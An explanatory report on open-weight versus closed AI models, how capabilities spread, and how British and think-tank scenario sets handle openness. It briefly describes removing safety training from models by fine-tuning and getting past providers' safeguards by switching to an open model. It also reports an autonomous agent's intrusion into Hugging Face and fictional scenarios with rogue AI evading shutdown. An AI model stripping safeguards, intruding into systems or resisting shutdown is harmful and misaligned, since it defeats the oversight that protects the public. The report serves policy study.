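# Model Openness and Capability Diffusion in AI Scenarios

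## Open weights, closed models and scenario planning

Model openness is the degree to which an AI developer lets outsiders hold, inspect and alter the models it has trained. Some companies publish models for anyone to download. Others keep their best models on computers they control and sell access, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. The choice affects capability diffusion, which is the spread of the best models' capabilities from the first developer to other actors. Capabilities can also spread when outsiders steal a model or build an equivalent.

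People who write scenarios about the future of AI have to assume, explicitly or by default, how fast capabilities spread. A scenario in which one company holds the most capable model for three years unfolds very differently from one in which everyone has it within months. It is unclear how much of the difference between AI futures depends on the speed of diffusion, and how much depends on other factors, such as how capable the models get or whether they do what their developers intend.

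### What a downloaded model allows

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. During training, software feeds the model an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the target. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model and change it.

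Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to a service the developer controls. Closed models have generally held the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. However, Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind the best public closed ones on December 3, 2026.

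A hospital that downloads a model can run it on its own machines without sending patient records outside the hospital. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, names health care and finance as fields where this matters. But this privacy also prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used. The operator of a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests and ban accounts, and none of these measures work on a copy running on someone else's machines.

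Anyone who holds the weights can also alter the model, including the parts meant to keep it safe. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests and then add filters around it. The filters are trivial to switch off on a downloaded copy, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and further training can undo the refusals. According to a talk by an MIT researcher, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, current defences break after only dozens of training steps. Users often trick closed models into giving forbidden answers too, but the developer can notice and fix the weakness.

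Finally, a downloaded copy of an open-weight model is permanent. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counts this as a benefit in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), because people who build on the model know that the provider can't change or retire it. But it also means that nobody can recall a dangerous model.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

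Press coverage often calls all of these models open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more strictly. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and information about the training data. The developer can withhold data it has no right to share, but must describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

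Few well-known models come close to full openness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo as models that publish data and code as well as weights, and Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as models that publish only weights. Nvidia's Nemotron falls between the two groups, with much but not all of its data published. Some licences also forbid particular uses, although NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce.

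For most questions about diffusion, the weights matter most because they are enough to run and alter the model. But people can't learn from them how to make the next one, so a country that relies on downloaded weights depends on someone else deciding to publish newer models.

### What training, fine-tuning and inference cost

Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found in 2024 that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing such a model, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. It projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These figures are for single runs, but most of the computing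 goes into the experiments around them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. Whole-company computing bills are larger still, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026.

Fine-tuning means carrying on the training of a finished model with a much smaller set of new examples, say legal documents, or text in a language that the original data neglected. It takes far less computing power, money and skill than training from scratch, and NTIA expected the gap to keep widening. How much less depends on the method. Adjusting every weight can take several times the memory needed just to run the model, because the software has to store a correction and some running averages for each weight. Cheaper methods freeze the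 original weights and train a small add-on, which for a small model is a job for a single graphics card. Some alterations need no new data at all: quantization stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and pruning deletes some of them. (Distillation is a related technique with a different starting point: a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. It requires the stronger model's answers but not its weights.)

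The first obstacle to inference, or running a finished model, is memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Nvidia. Only 104 billion are active at a time, but all 2.8 trillion must be held in memory. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Thunder Compute, a firm that rents out chips, puts the practical figure at about 1.56 terabytes and concludes that the model requires several linked servers. AMD describes a setup on one server with eight of its own accelerators, which have about 2.5 terabytes of memory in total. Both firms have a commercial interest, but by these figures the model would fit on a single server whose chips have that much memory. Eight of Nvidia's older H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, would hold less than half of it. Once a model is running, the cost per task can be low. AISI priced one long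 simulated cyberattack at roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A mid-sized organisation can run a near-frontier model, but hardware is still an obstacle. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, making it the most common answer. The best model that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top model on the index Mozilla used. Hardware also limits how many copies an organisation can run. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier-model agents at once worldwide, or billions with efficient open models. A group with one server could run only a tiny share of these. In a scenario where "everyone" has a model, the number of copies each of them can run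 matters a good deal.

### How scenario planning works

A scenario is a coherent story about how the future might go, with the causes worked through, rather than a forecast of what will happen. The best-known early case comes from the oil company Shell. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2026) recounts that a small group of planners in London wrote several energy scenarios, one of which anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the Arab-Israeli War of 1973. Shell ignored the scenarios, in part because too few of its top leaders had taken part in the work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* recommends the method to managers as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision.

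The case for using scenario planning on AI rests largely on the poor record of the alternatives. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out that AI experts disagree widely, and that the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. An analysis of a different set of AI questions found better results for the site. The group treats scenarios as a complement to forecasting, useful partly for identifying which questions are worth forecasting.

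*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for British civil servants from the Government Office for Science, sets out the most common method for building scenarios. Participants list everything that might drive change in their field, then place each driver on a grid according to how important it is and how certain its outcome is. Drivers that are both important and uncertain are called critical uncertainties, and the handbook suggests collecting at least ten. For each one, the group writes down two opposite outcomes, which become the ends of an axis. These outcomes have to be far apart, but one need not be good and the other bad. The group then picks two independent axes and crosses them to get four combinations of extremes. Participants work out what life would be like under each combination and write it up as a story.

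AI has more than two important uncertainties, so scenario sets get larger and need pruning. The same office began its first AI scenarios in 2023 with five axes of two values each, which gives 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for a final five. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that work with six axes. One, "Distribution and model access", runs from a few companies and countries monopolising the frontier, with closed models far ahead, to many competing, with open-weight models about as capable as closed ones. A study by Kilian and colleagues, described by Convergence Analysis, uses 14 variables, including diffusion, whose values combine into more than 15 million scenarios.

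Openness qualifies as a critical uncertainty on both counts. NTIA argued in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* that openness tends to multiply the uses of a technology, and so probably increases both benefits and risks. The agency could not say which would grow more. The effect of openness also depends on the other variables, including capability. Wide access to a model that can write passable emails has different consequences from wide access to one that can break into a bank's computer systems, which is a reason to vary the axes together instead of one at a time.

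Some scenarios don't come from a grid. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, contrasts multi-branch sets with *What 2026 looks like*, a single detailed narrative that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. In a single narrative, the speed of diffusion is one detail among many, and readers have to look for it. Neither format supplies probabilities by itself, and the Government Office for Science explicitly leaves likelihoods out. A set of scenarios can show how much would change if diffusion were fast, but finding out whether it will be fast requires measurement.

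### One story with one answer changed

Suppose a company finishes a model that can find and exploit flaws in almost any software within hours. The company tells its government but doesn't put the model on sale. Who else has the model six months later?

If the answer is nobody, the company and the government spend the summer going through the software that banks, hospitals and power grids run on. By September the large vendors have issued fixes. The story's tension is over whom the company helps first, what it charges and what the government wants in return, and no outsider can check the company's claims.

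If an open-weight model with the same ability appears in September, the summer goes exactly as before. But thousands of small hospitals and town waterworks have not installed the fixes, and any extortion gang with a rented server can use the model to find them. A security firm in Nairobi can also run the model on its clients' systems without asking permission, and the first company can no longer dictate the price. In March the government could set rules by calling one chief executive, but after the September release no single person controls access to the ability.

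A foreign intelligence service could instead copy the weights in April without anyone noticing. People would still believe that only one copy exists, and they would release the fixes at a pace based on that belief.

The model and the date the company finished it are the same in all three versions. Some dangers are also the same. If the model had aims that conflicted with the company's, a single copy on the company's own servers could be enough to cause a disaster, and a slow spread would not by itself prevent it.

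A capability can reach other actors by three routes. In a release, the developer publishes the model's weights. In a theft, someone takes a closed model's weights by breaking in or with an insider's help. In replication, another developer trains its own model to the same level, often for much less money because the leader has already shown what works, and sometimes with the help of distillation. These routes can combine, as when a second company matches a closed model and then publishes its own weights.

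## What capability diffusion is and which quantities describe it

A capability has diffused to an actor when that actor can do what the frontier model could do, without needing the first developer's continued permission. The actor can be a state, a company, a hospital or one programmer with a good computer. The definition only works for a named capability, since it is hard to say whether "AI" as a whole has diffused. Commey argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion. One can therefore ask when a particular actor first had a good enough substitute for a particular capability.

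That date differs by actor, and Commey offers a simple model of the wait. Each route to the capability, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, has a constant rate of success per year. If the routes are independent, their rates add up to a total rate λ, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey assumes illustrative values of λ: 0.95 for well-resourced attackers, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which gives about 1.43 years. If theft contributes 0.30 of the attackers' 0.95, perfect security at the AI companies would lengthen the attackers' average wait to about 1.54 years, but it would not stop them. The model is weak in treating actors as independent of each other, because thousands of them get the weights at about the same time when a developer publishes them.

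### Openness, concentration, adoption and hosted access

Openness is a developer's choice about how widely to share a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the options on a spectrum from internal use only, through hosted services, to publishing weights, data and code without restriction. Capabilities can diffuse even if every leading developer keeps its models closed, because others can steal or replicate them. An open release can also spread capabilities less than it seems to. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from access, which also requires hardware, technical skill and a model that suits the user's language and task.

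Concentration describes how many developers lead. The British government's 2026 scenarios put it on the same axis as the gap between open and closed models, but the two can change independently. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As training gets more efficient, more actors can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), but every budget, including the leader's, also buys more performance (the performance effect). In their example, a large investor reaches "Capability X" first, followed by a mid-sized company and finally an individual, by which time the large investor is far past X. So a capability can spread quickly while the same company stays in the lead. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which a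 leader had almost nothing left to gain from spending more.

People often infer diffusion from adoption, meaning how much people use AI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, were general-purpose models less than a year old. It treats this as evidence of how quickly such models were diffusing. But download counts don't show how close those models were to the frontier, or whether the people downloading them could run them. A capability can also diffuse with almost no change in adoption, as when it reaches a single extortion gang. Policy writers use the word differently. In Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, an American "diffusion strategy" means getting other countries to use American AI, which could leave them more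 dependent on the first developers.

Hosted access is the hardest of the four to separate from diffusion. Pilz and colleagues count it as an alternative means of diffusion, which is reasonable when asking what a small firm can do. For scenarios it is safer to treat it separately, because the provider can refuse or withdraw access. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Commey, its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on machines they controlled. Nobody has measured how often this happens to defenders. Governments also worry about losing access. After the United States blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main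 reaction abroad, according to Stanford FSI, was concern about an American "kill switch".

The boundary is less clear when a provider lets customers fine-tune a closed model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. They altered the model without having its weights. This falls short of diffusion because OpenAI could still have closed their account.

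### Five quantities to set

The best-known quantity is the lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching it. Other things equal, a longer lag gives defenders more time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period the adaptation buffer, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. In a scenario with a two-year lag, a hospital can replace its old equipment, but with a three-month lag it can at best install emergency fixes. A three-month lag also means a larger gap in capability when progress is fast.

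The lag is different from the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights. Commey found that this delay was 264 days for the largest version of GPT-2, 11 days for Kimi K3, and zero for Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Commey suggests recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the day a given actor has the model working. The last date usually matters most to a story and is also the hardest to observe.

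Replication cost is what a developer must spend to match a capability level someone else has already reached. It can fall very fast. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If this cost alone falls, the spread of capabilities depends less on anyone's decision to publish. For example, if the only company releasing strong open models stops, someone else trains the next one if replication cost is low, but open models stay at their current level if it is high. Toner draws a related policy distinction between following the frontier, which a government can do by watching the few largest training runs, and containing a fixed ability, which requires watching more and more people as the price drops.

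A scenario should set the number of actors able to run a model separately from the number able to retrain it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that loading Llama 3.1 405B in a compressed format takes 405 gigabytes of memory, while fully fine-tuning it takes 3.25 terabytes, eight times as much. Access to computing hardware also varies by country. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, cited by Gomes, found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and only 30 of those had the graphics processors that AI uses.

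If the number of actors rises and nothing else changes, the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster rises too. Suppose each actor has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. With ten actors, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 1%, and with a thousand it is about 63%. This calculation leaves out bargaining and anything the extra actors might do to prevent disasters. Ten actors might agree on a rule and check that the others keep it, but a thousand almost certainly could not.

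The hardware needed to run a model partly determines how many actors can run it, and it also affects how well governments can oversee them. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors for running Llama 3.1 405B locally cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek v3 $256,000, before paying for servers. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. If the same number of users run a model on laptops instead of in a data centre, a government loses sight of them and can't easily inspect or switch off so many separate machines. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that large-scale use currently depends on specialised chips in centralised clusters, where authorities can intervene.

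The final setting is whether safeguards survive release. If they did, a developer could release a model for harmless uses while blocking many of the dangerous ones, and a short lag would be much less alarming. At present, anyone with modest skill can remove them. But Commey argues that removable safeguards can still deter casual users, and assumes for illustration that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse while making defensive work 13% less effective. This setting should therefore also vary by actor, since a safeguard that stops an angry teenager may do nothing against a state laboratory.

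### Two futures with the same lag

Suppose a closed model can imitate anyone's voice on the phone, in any language, well enough to fool their family, and an open-weight model can do the same six months later. The two futures below both have this six-month lag but otherwise differ. All the figures are invented.

| Quantity | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | 6 months | 6 months |
| Replication cost | $500 million | $2 million |
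| Hardware to run it | 64 linked accelerators | A good laptop |
| Actors able to run it | About 300 | Tens of millions |
| Actors able to retrain it | About 50 | Thousands |
| Safeguards after release | Resist most tampering | Gone in an afternoon |

In Future A, banks, phone companies and governments run the open model. A fraud gang has to rent machines from one of a few dozen data centres, whose owners can check what their customers are doing. The model also still refuses most requests to impersonate someone. Fraud rises a little. The next year the open developer stops publishing its models. Nobody else will spend half a billion dollars to give a model away, so small banks have to buy their fraud detection from the closed company at whatever price it sets.

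In Future B, the gangs start calling within a week. Banks lose a lot of money before they stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. Families agree on passwords. A savings cooperative in Kenya trains a detector on Swahili calls without asking anyone's permission. When the original open developer stops publishing, hardly anyone notices, because several universities have already trained their own versions.

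A forecaster who knew only the lag could not tell these futures apart. The settings tend to move together, since a more efficient model is usually cheaper to train and to run, but they can vary separately. Kimi K3, for example, needs powerful hardware, yet its safeguards give no more protection against a skilled user than those of a small model.

### Four hard cases

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but Commey reports that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked accelerators. The weights fit on one very large server, so the recommendation presumably has more to do with serving the model at a useful speed. The capability has therefore diffused to cloud companies, large firms and states, but not to a village clinic, which can still rent the model from a cloud company. This hosted access is harder to lose than access to a closed service, because if one host refuses a customer, the customer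 can go to another.

Suppose a single state secretly steals a closed model's weights. The capability has diffused to one actor, but the lag doesn't change, because it tracks open-weight models, and no public benchmark would reveal the theft. Commey analyses a similar case, in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Keeping the original closed no longer slows that state down, but it keeps the model from domestic defenders. Closure is then worthwhile only if the casual misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users lose.

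A cheap closed service available to everyone is the opposite case, with enormous adoption and no diffusion. Its effect on jobs might be about the same as an open model's, so a labour-market scenario should set the level of hosted access directly, and diffusion matters less there. Its effect on power would differ, because the provider could raise prices or cut off a country. Gomes argues that cheap hosted AI replaces a dependence on hardware with a dependence on platforms. The arrangement may also be unstable, because others could distil the model by training on its answers.

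The last case, a world that relies on open models from one country, is not far from the present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes Chinese developers as particularly important providers of open-weight models. These developers compete hard. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* recounts that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took the open-weight lead in June 2026, and that Alibaba announced a rival to Moonshot's Kimi K3 three days after Kimi K3 launched. Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). But one government could tell all three companies to stop releasing weights. Existing copies would still work, but if closed models kept improving, the lag would grow by a month every month until a developer elsewhere caught up. How long that took would depend largely on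 the replication cost.

### Who decides how fast capabilities spread

Some of these quantities depend on technical facts that nobody chooses. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) contrasts a "Big Compute" world, in which strong models need huge, visible computing clusters, with a "Proliferation" world of small models that people can train and alter out of sight. Which one arrives depends partly on how efficient algorithms can become. Kembery compares this to the physicist Emilio Segrè's remark that the atomic bomb project would have failed if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two.

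Other quantities depend on what developers and governments decide. A developer may keep a model on a hosted service to protect subscription income, as Commey notes, or may publish the weights to undercut a competitor's product. Governments have uneven influence. American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.

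This complicates the use of diffusion as an axis, because an axis works best for things the reader of the scenarios can't control. A health ministry in a small country has almost no control over the speed of diffusion. Stanford FSI similarly sees a central uncertainty for national strategies in whether a few companies pull away or open models stay competitive. For Anthropic or the White House, the speed of diffusion is partly a choice. If they put it on an axis, they may prepare for a future that their own release or security policy would bring about.

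Capability and diffusion may not be independent axes. Developers are likely to publish less as their models become more dangerous, so a grid that crosses the two gives as much space to very dangerous models released immediately as to more plausible combinations. It would be better to put replication cost and hardware needs on the diffusion axis, and to treat publication, security and export rules as decisions that actors make within each scenario. This separation is still imperfect, because chip controls give developers a reason to look for cheaper training methods, and any they find would also lower the replication cost.

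## How published AI scenario sets treat openness and access

Most published scenario sets have a variable related to openness, but it usually also covers something else, such as how many companies lead the field. The British government's two sets are the easiest to examine because every scenario in them has numerical scores.

### The British scenarios of 2023

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, to feed into the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The published version, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), names five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. GO-Science cut the 32 possible combinations of extremes to five scenarios, then scored each one from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

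| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The access score is either 5 or 1. Two scenarios score 5, for different reasons. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release highly capable open-source models that behave unpredictably, and misuse and accidents do serious harm. In "AI Wild West", many actors, including authoritarian states, own and run moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle with the sheer number of them. So even in 2023, a single score covered both the release of a strong model and the spread of ownership among many developers.

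The scores make it hard to tell what effect openness has. Both scenarios with wide access have a safety score of 1 or 2, and all three with narrow access have a 4 or 5, so the harm could come from wide access or from models that were unsafe to begin with. The closest to a controlled comparison is between "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", which both score 5 on capability and have opposite access scores. But they also differ in safety, use and cooperation.

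This is partly by design. GO-Science left out UK policy interventions so that officials could test their own, and it avoided largely benign scenarios, which rules out a world where open models are everywhere and mostly work well. Elsewhere in the document, it treats openness as a trade-off. Open models could speed up innovation, let more people look for faults and reduce market concentration, but they would also let anyone adapt a powerful system. GO-Science also points out that laws for such models might have to cover every developer and user, not only the original creator.

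### The 2026 set

The Government Office for Science replaced these scenarios in June 2026. The new "Distribution and model access" axis covers market concentration, the gap between open and closed models, and price. At the low end, a few companies dominate, and high costs and restricted releases limit the public's access to the best systems. At the high end, everyone can afford these systems. The table breaks the axis into these parts, using the office's descriptions from each story.

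| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Who leads | Open models | Price and public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | The US, narrowly | Gap has narrowed | Widely affordable |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | Many US, European and Chinese providers | Gap has narrowed significantly | Affordable |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Several US companies | Gap has partly narrowed | Computing shortages limit access to the best systems |
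| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Two US companies | About 18 months behind | Affordable for most uses |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | A US public-private partnership | Notable developers have stopped releasing them | Public about six months behind; fairly affordable |

"Open Frontier" also has a security score of only 2. In it, conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce, and progress slows after 2028. Businesses find they don't need the most advanced closed models for most work, so they switch to open ones that are cheaper and need less computing power. The leading developers' valuations fall, which triggers a wider market correction. By 2030 American, European and Chinese providers compete with each other, and middle-sized powers depend less on the United States. But Chinese systems have become the default outside the US and Europe, which creates a new dependence. Criminals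 and states use AI to run hacking campaigns lasting weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.

"Transformation Economy" is at the other end of the axis. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market because nobody else can pay for the training runs. From 2029, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. With an 18-month lag, an open model of that standard would appear in mid-2030 at the earliest, just as the story ends. Even so, existing open models give attackers significant help.

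The single distribution score combines several factors, which hides differences between scenarios. "Transformation Economy" gets a 1, the minimum, even though most uses of AI are affordable and an AI worker costs much less than a human one. A 1 is supposed to reflect high costs among other things, so market concentration and the gap between open and closed models must account for the score. "Slow Burn" and "Augmented Growth" both get a 3, but developers compete on price in one and a shortage of computing power restricts access in the other. The office also seems to have had trouble assigning the scores, since an annex gives "Slow Burn" a 2 for distribution while the scenario itself has a 3.

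The world of December 2026 would be just as hard to score. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed one, which suggests a 4 or 5, but a handful of companies in two countries build nearly all the leading models. That concentration suggests a 1 or 2, and a score of 3 would not reflect either fact.

### The combination that disappeared

In the 2026 set, the most widely distributed models are the least capable. No scenario has very capable models spreading quickly, as "Unpredictable Advanced AI" did in the 2023 set, where it scored 5 for both. The correlation between capability and access went from about +0.2 in the 2023 set to about −0.6 in the 2026 set, though a correlation across five hand-picked scenarios is weak evidence.

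According to an annex, the office merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Take-Off", the successor to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", because the two earlier scenarios overlapped. Both dealt with AI systems that pursue unintended goals, but their access scores were 5 and 1. The merged scenario has an access score of 2. "Open Frontier", the successor to "AI Wild West", kept its access score of 5, while its capability score fell from 3 to 1. The office says it lowered the capability score to represent a slowdown in progress.

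There is an argument for pairing rapid progress with restricted access. The Government Office for Science expects rapid progress to depend on enormous amounts of data and computing power, which would give large companies more control over access. If progress stalls, open developers have time to catch up. In the "Take-Off" scenario, developers also stop publishing to protect their model weights and limit misuse. The US government gets the best systems first, its closest intelligence allies get them some months later, and the public gets them some months after that.

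The office's own evidence casts some doubt on the pairing, however. The office concedes that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed during a period of rapid progress, and estimates it at around three months. Yet none of its scenarios combines fast progress with a short lag. The office wants its scenarios to be "stretching" and sets aside how likely they are, so it could have included at least one in which this combination continues to 2030.

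The omission has already affected Britain's Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios for its own planning. The department wanted to know how the health system would deploy advanced AI, so it assumed high capability and used "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", which score 3, 1 and 2 for distribution. This excluded the low-capability scenarios, including the only scenario with a distribution score of 5. A hospital planner might well want to know what happens when a model that can do most clerical and diagnostic work is free to download, but none of the three scenarios covers this.

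"Open Frontier" is still a harder test than its capability score suggests. The scale is relative to what is plausible in 2030, so a score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. The models in this story outperform experts at software engineering and cybersecurity. Operators occasionally lose control of them, and rogue systems have gathered resources and evaded shutdown. A cybersecurity official can use the story to study fast diffusion, but it is much less useful to someone worried about the open release of a model that can automate AI research, because none of the models in the story can do that.

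The new set allows one better comparison than the old one did. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have the same capability score, but distribution is 3 in "Slow Burn" and 5 in "Open Frontier", while security falls from 4 to 2. Defenders generally keep pace with attackers in "Slow Burn", even though the gap between open and closed models has narrowed there too and spending cuts have held back safety research in both scenarios. Wider adoption and worse international relations may account for part of the difference in security. The rest would have to come from closing what remains of the open-closed gap, and the office doesn't explain why that would have such a large effect.

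### Openness inside concentration

Other scenario writers use concentration of control as an axis and deal with openness inside the stories. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, arranges five scenarios, each with two endings, by how fast AI progresses and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced development. The think tank admits that these dimensions are "not precisely defined". In "Big AI", for instance, power is plainly concentrated, but five American companies share it.

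The two axes simplify a longer list. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 parameters and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gives 512 combinations. One of the nine is whether anyone has published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Centre included it because powerful open models would make large-scale misuse much more likely and limit how far one actor could pull ahead. It classed security at AI companies as an upstream factor because poor security matters mainly by letting weights leak or rivals catch up.

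A fixed threshold of 10²⁷ training operations can't show how far open models are behind. In one ending of "Big AI", the largest training runs are on course to pass 10²⁸ operations by the end of 2027. An open model could then pass the threshold with about a tenth of the leader's training computation. If an efficient developer built an open model that matched the leader with fewer than 10²⁷ operations, it would not pass.

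The two endings of "Big AI" show how much openness can matter when concentration stays high. They share a history up to early 2027. After a disappointing release, OmniAI, a fictional American developer of open models, gives in to investors who want it to sell its best models instead of giving them away. After a wave of deepfakes, the White House moves to restrict open weights.

In "The agent economy", the US effectively bans the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU responds by requiring any model built with public money to be open-weight, and a European company produces a competitive model. People who dislike the American services can often switch to slightly weaker open ones. In "Silicon blackmail", the President instead bars cloud providers from hosting large training runs for open-weight models, claims authority over providers abroad, and threatens tighter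 chip controls. Most open options disappear. When American companies hint that they might leave Europe, the threat is serious because customers have nowhere else to go.

The same five companies dominate in both endings, so a concentration score would barely distinguish one ending from the other. The main difference is whether customers have an alternative, which depends largely on the availability of open models. In the first ending, Europe's success in building its own computing infrastructure also helps give customers an alternative.

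Openness has a more visible role in "Decentralised mayhem", one ending of the slow-progress scenario "Plateau". A closed developer makes a breakthrough in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), and four months later OmniAI releases a rival open model. OmniAI withholds the software that makes the model a reliable agent and adds safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. Enthusiasts soon build their own agent software, and in December 2027 a research group breaks the safeguards without degrading the model. Hackers then overwhelm small companies and local governments. The US, the EU and China eventually ban the open publication of large models, but the copies already in circulation remain, and closed companies make good money selling defences.

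As in the British set of 2026, the disaster involving open models happens in a world of slow progress. After DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open models, the think tank added an ending with a wider range of developers to its fast scenario, "Take-off". However, a wider range of developers does not necessarily mean that anyone can download their models.

The think tank also left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible but less relevant to policy, and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. A gentler ending to "Plateau" does have widespread open AI, but developers there publish only older models or smaller versions. Omitting the benign futures is defensible in a set meant to prepare governments for trouble, but it means that the number of open scenarios that end badly isn't evidence about open models. The coding also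 can't record whether people misuse open models, because the misuse parameter covers safeguards on closed models and on biological design tools.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, used a similar axis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) sorts eight scenarios by how centralised AGI development is and by the geopolitical result. RAND's newsletter, reprinted by geopolitic.ro (2025), describes three. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves others trailing. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens its rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

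Centralised development and fast diffusion can occur together, though. If only one company can afford to train AGI and it publishes the weights, development is as centralised as it could be, but every government with a data centre can run the result. If six countries each build AGI in a secret laboratory, development is decentralised, but a hospital or a criminal gang still has no access. An axis that measures who builds the models would put the company's world next to "The New '90s" and the six laboratories next to "Cold War 2", which would be the wrong way round for a small country or anyone worried about terrorism.

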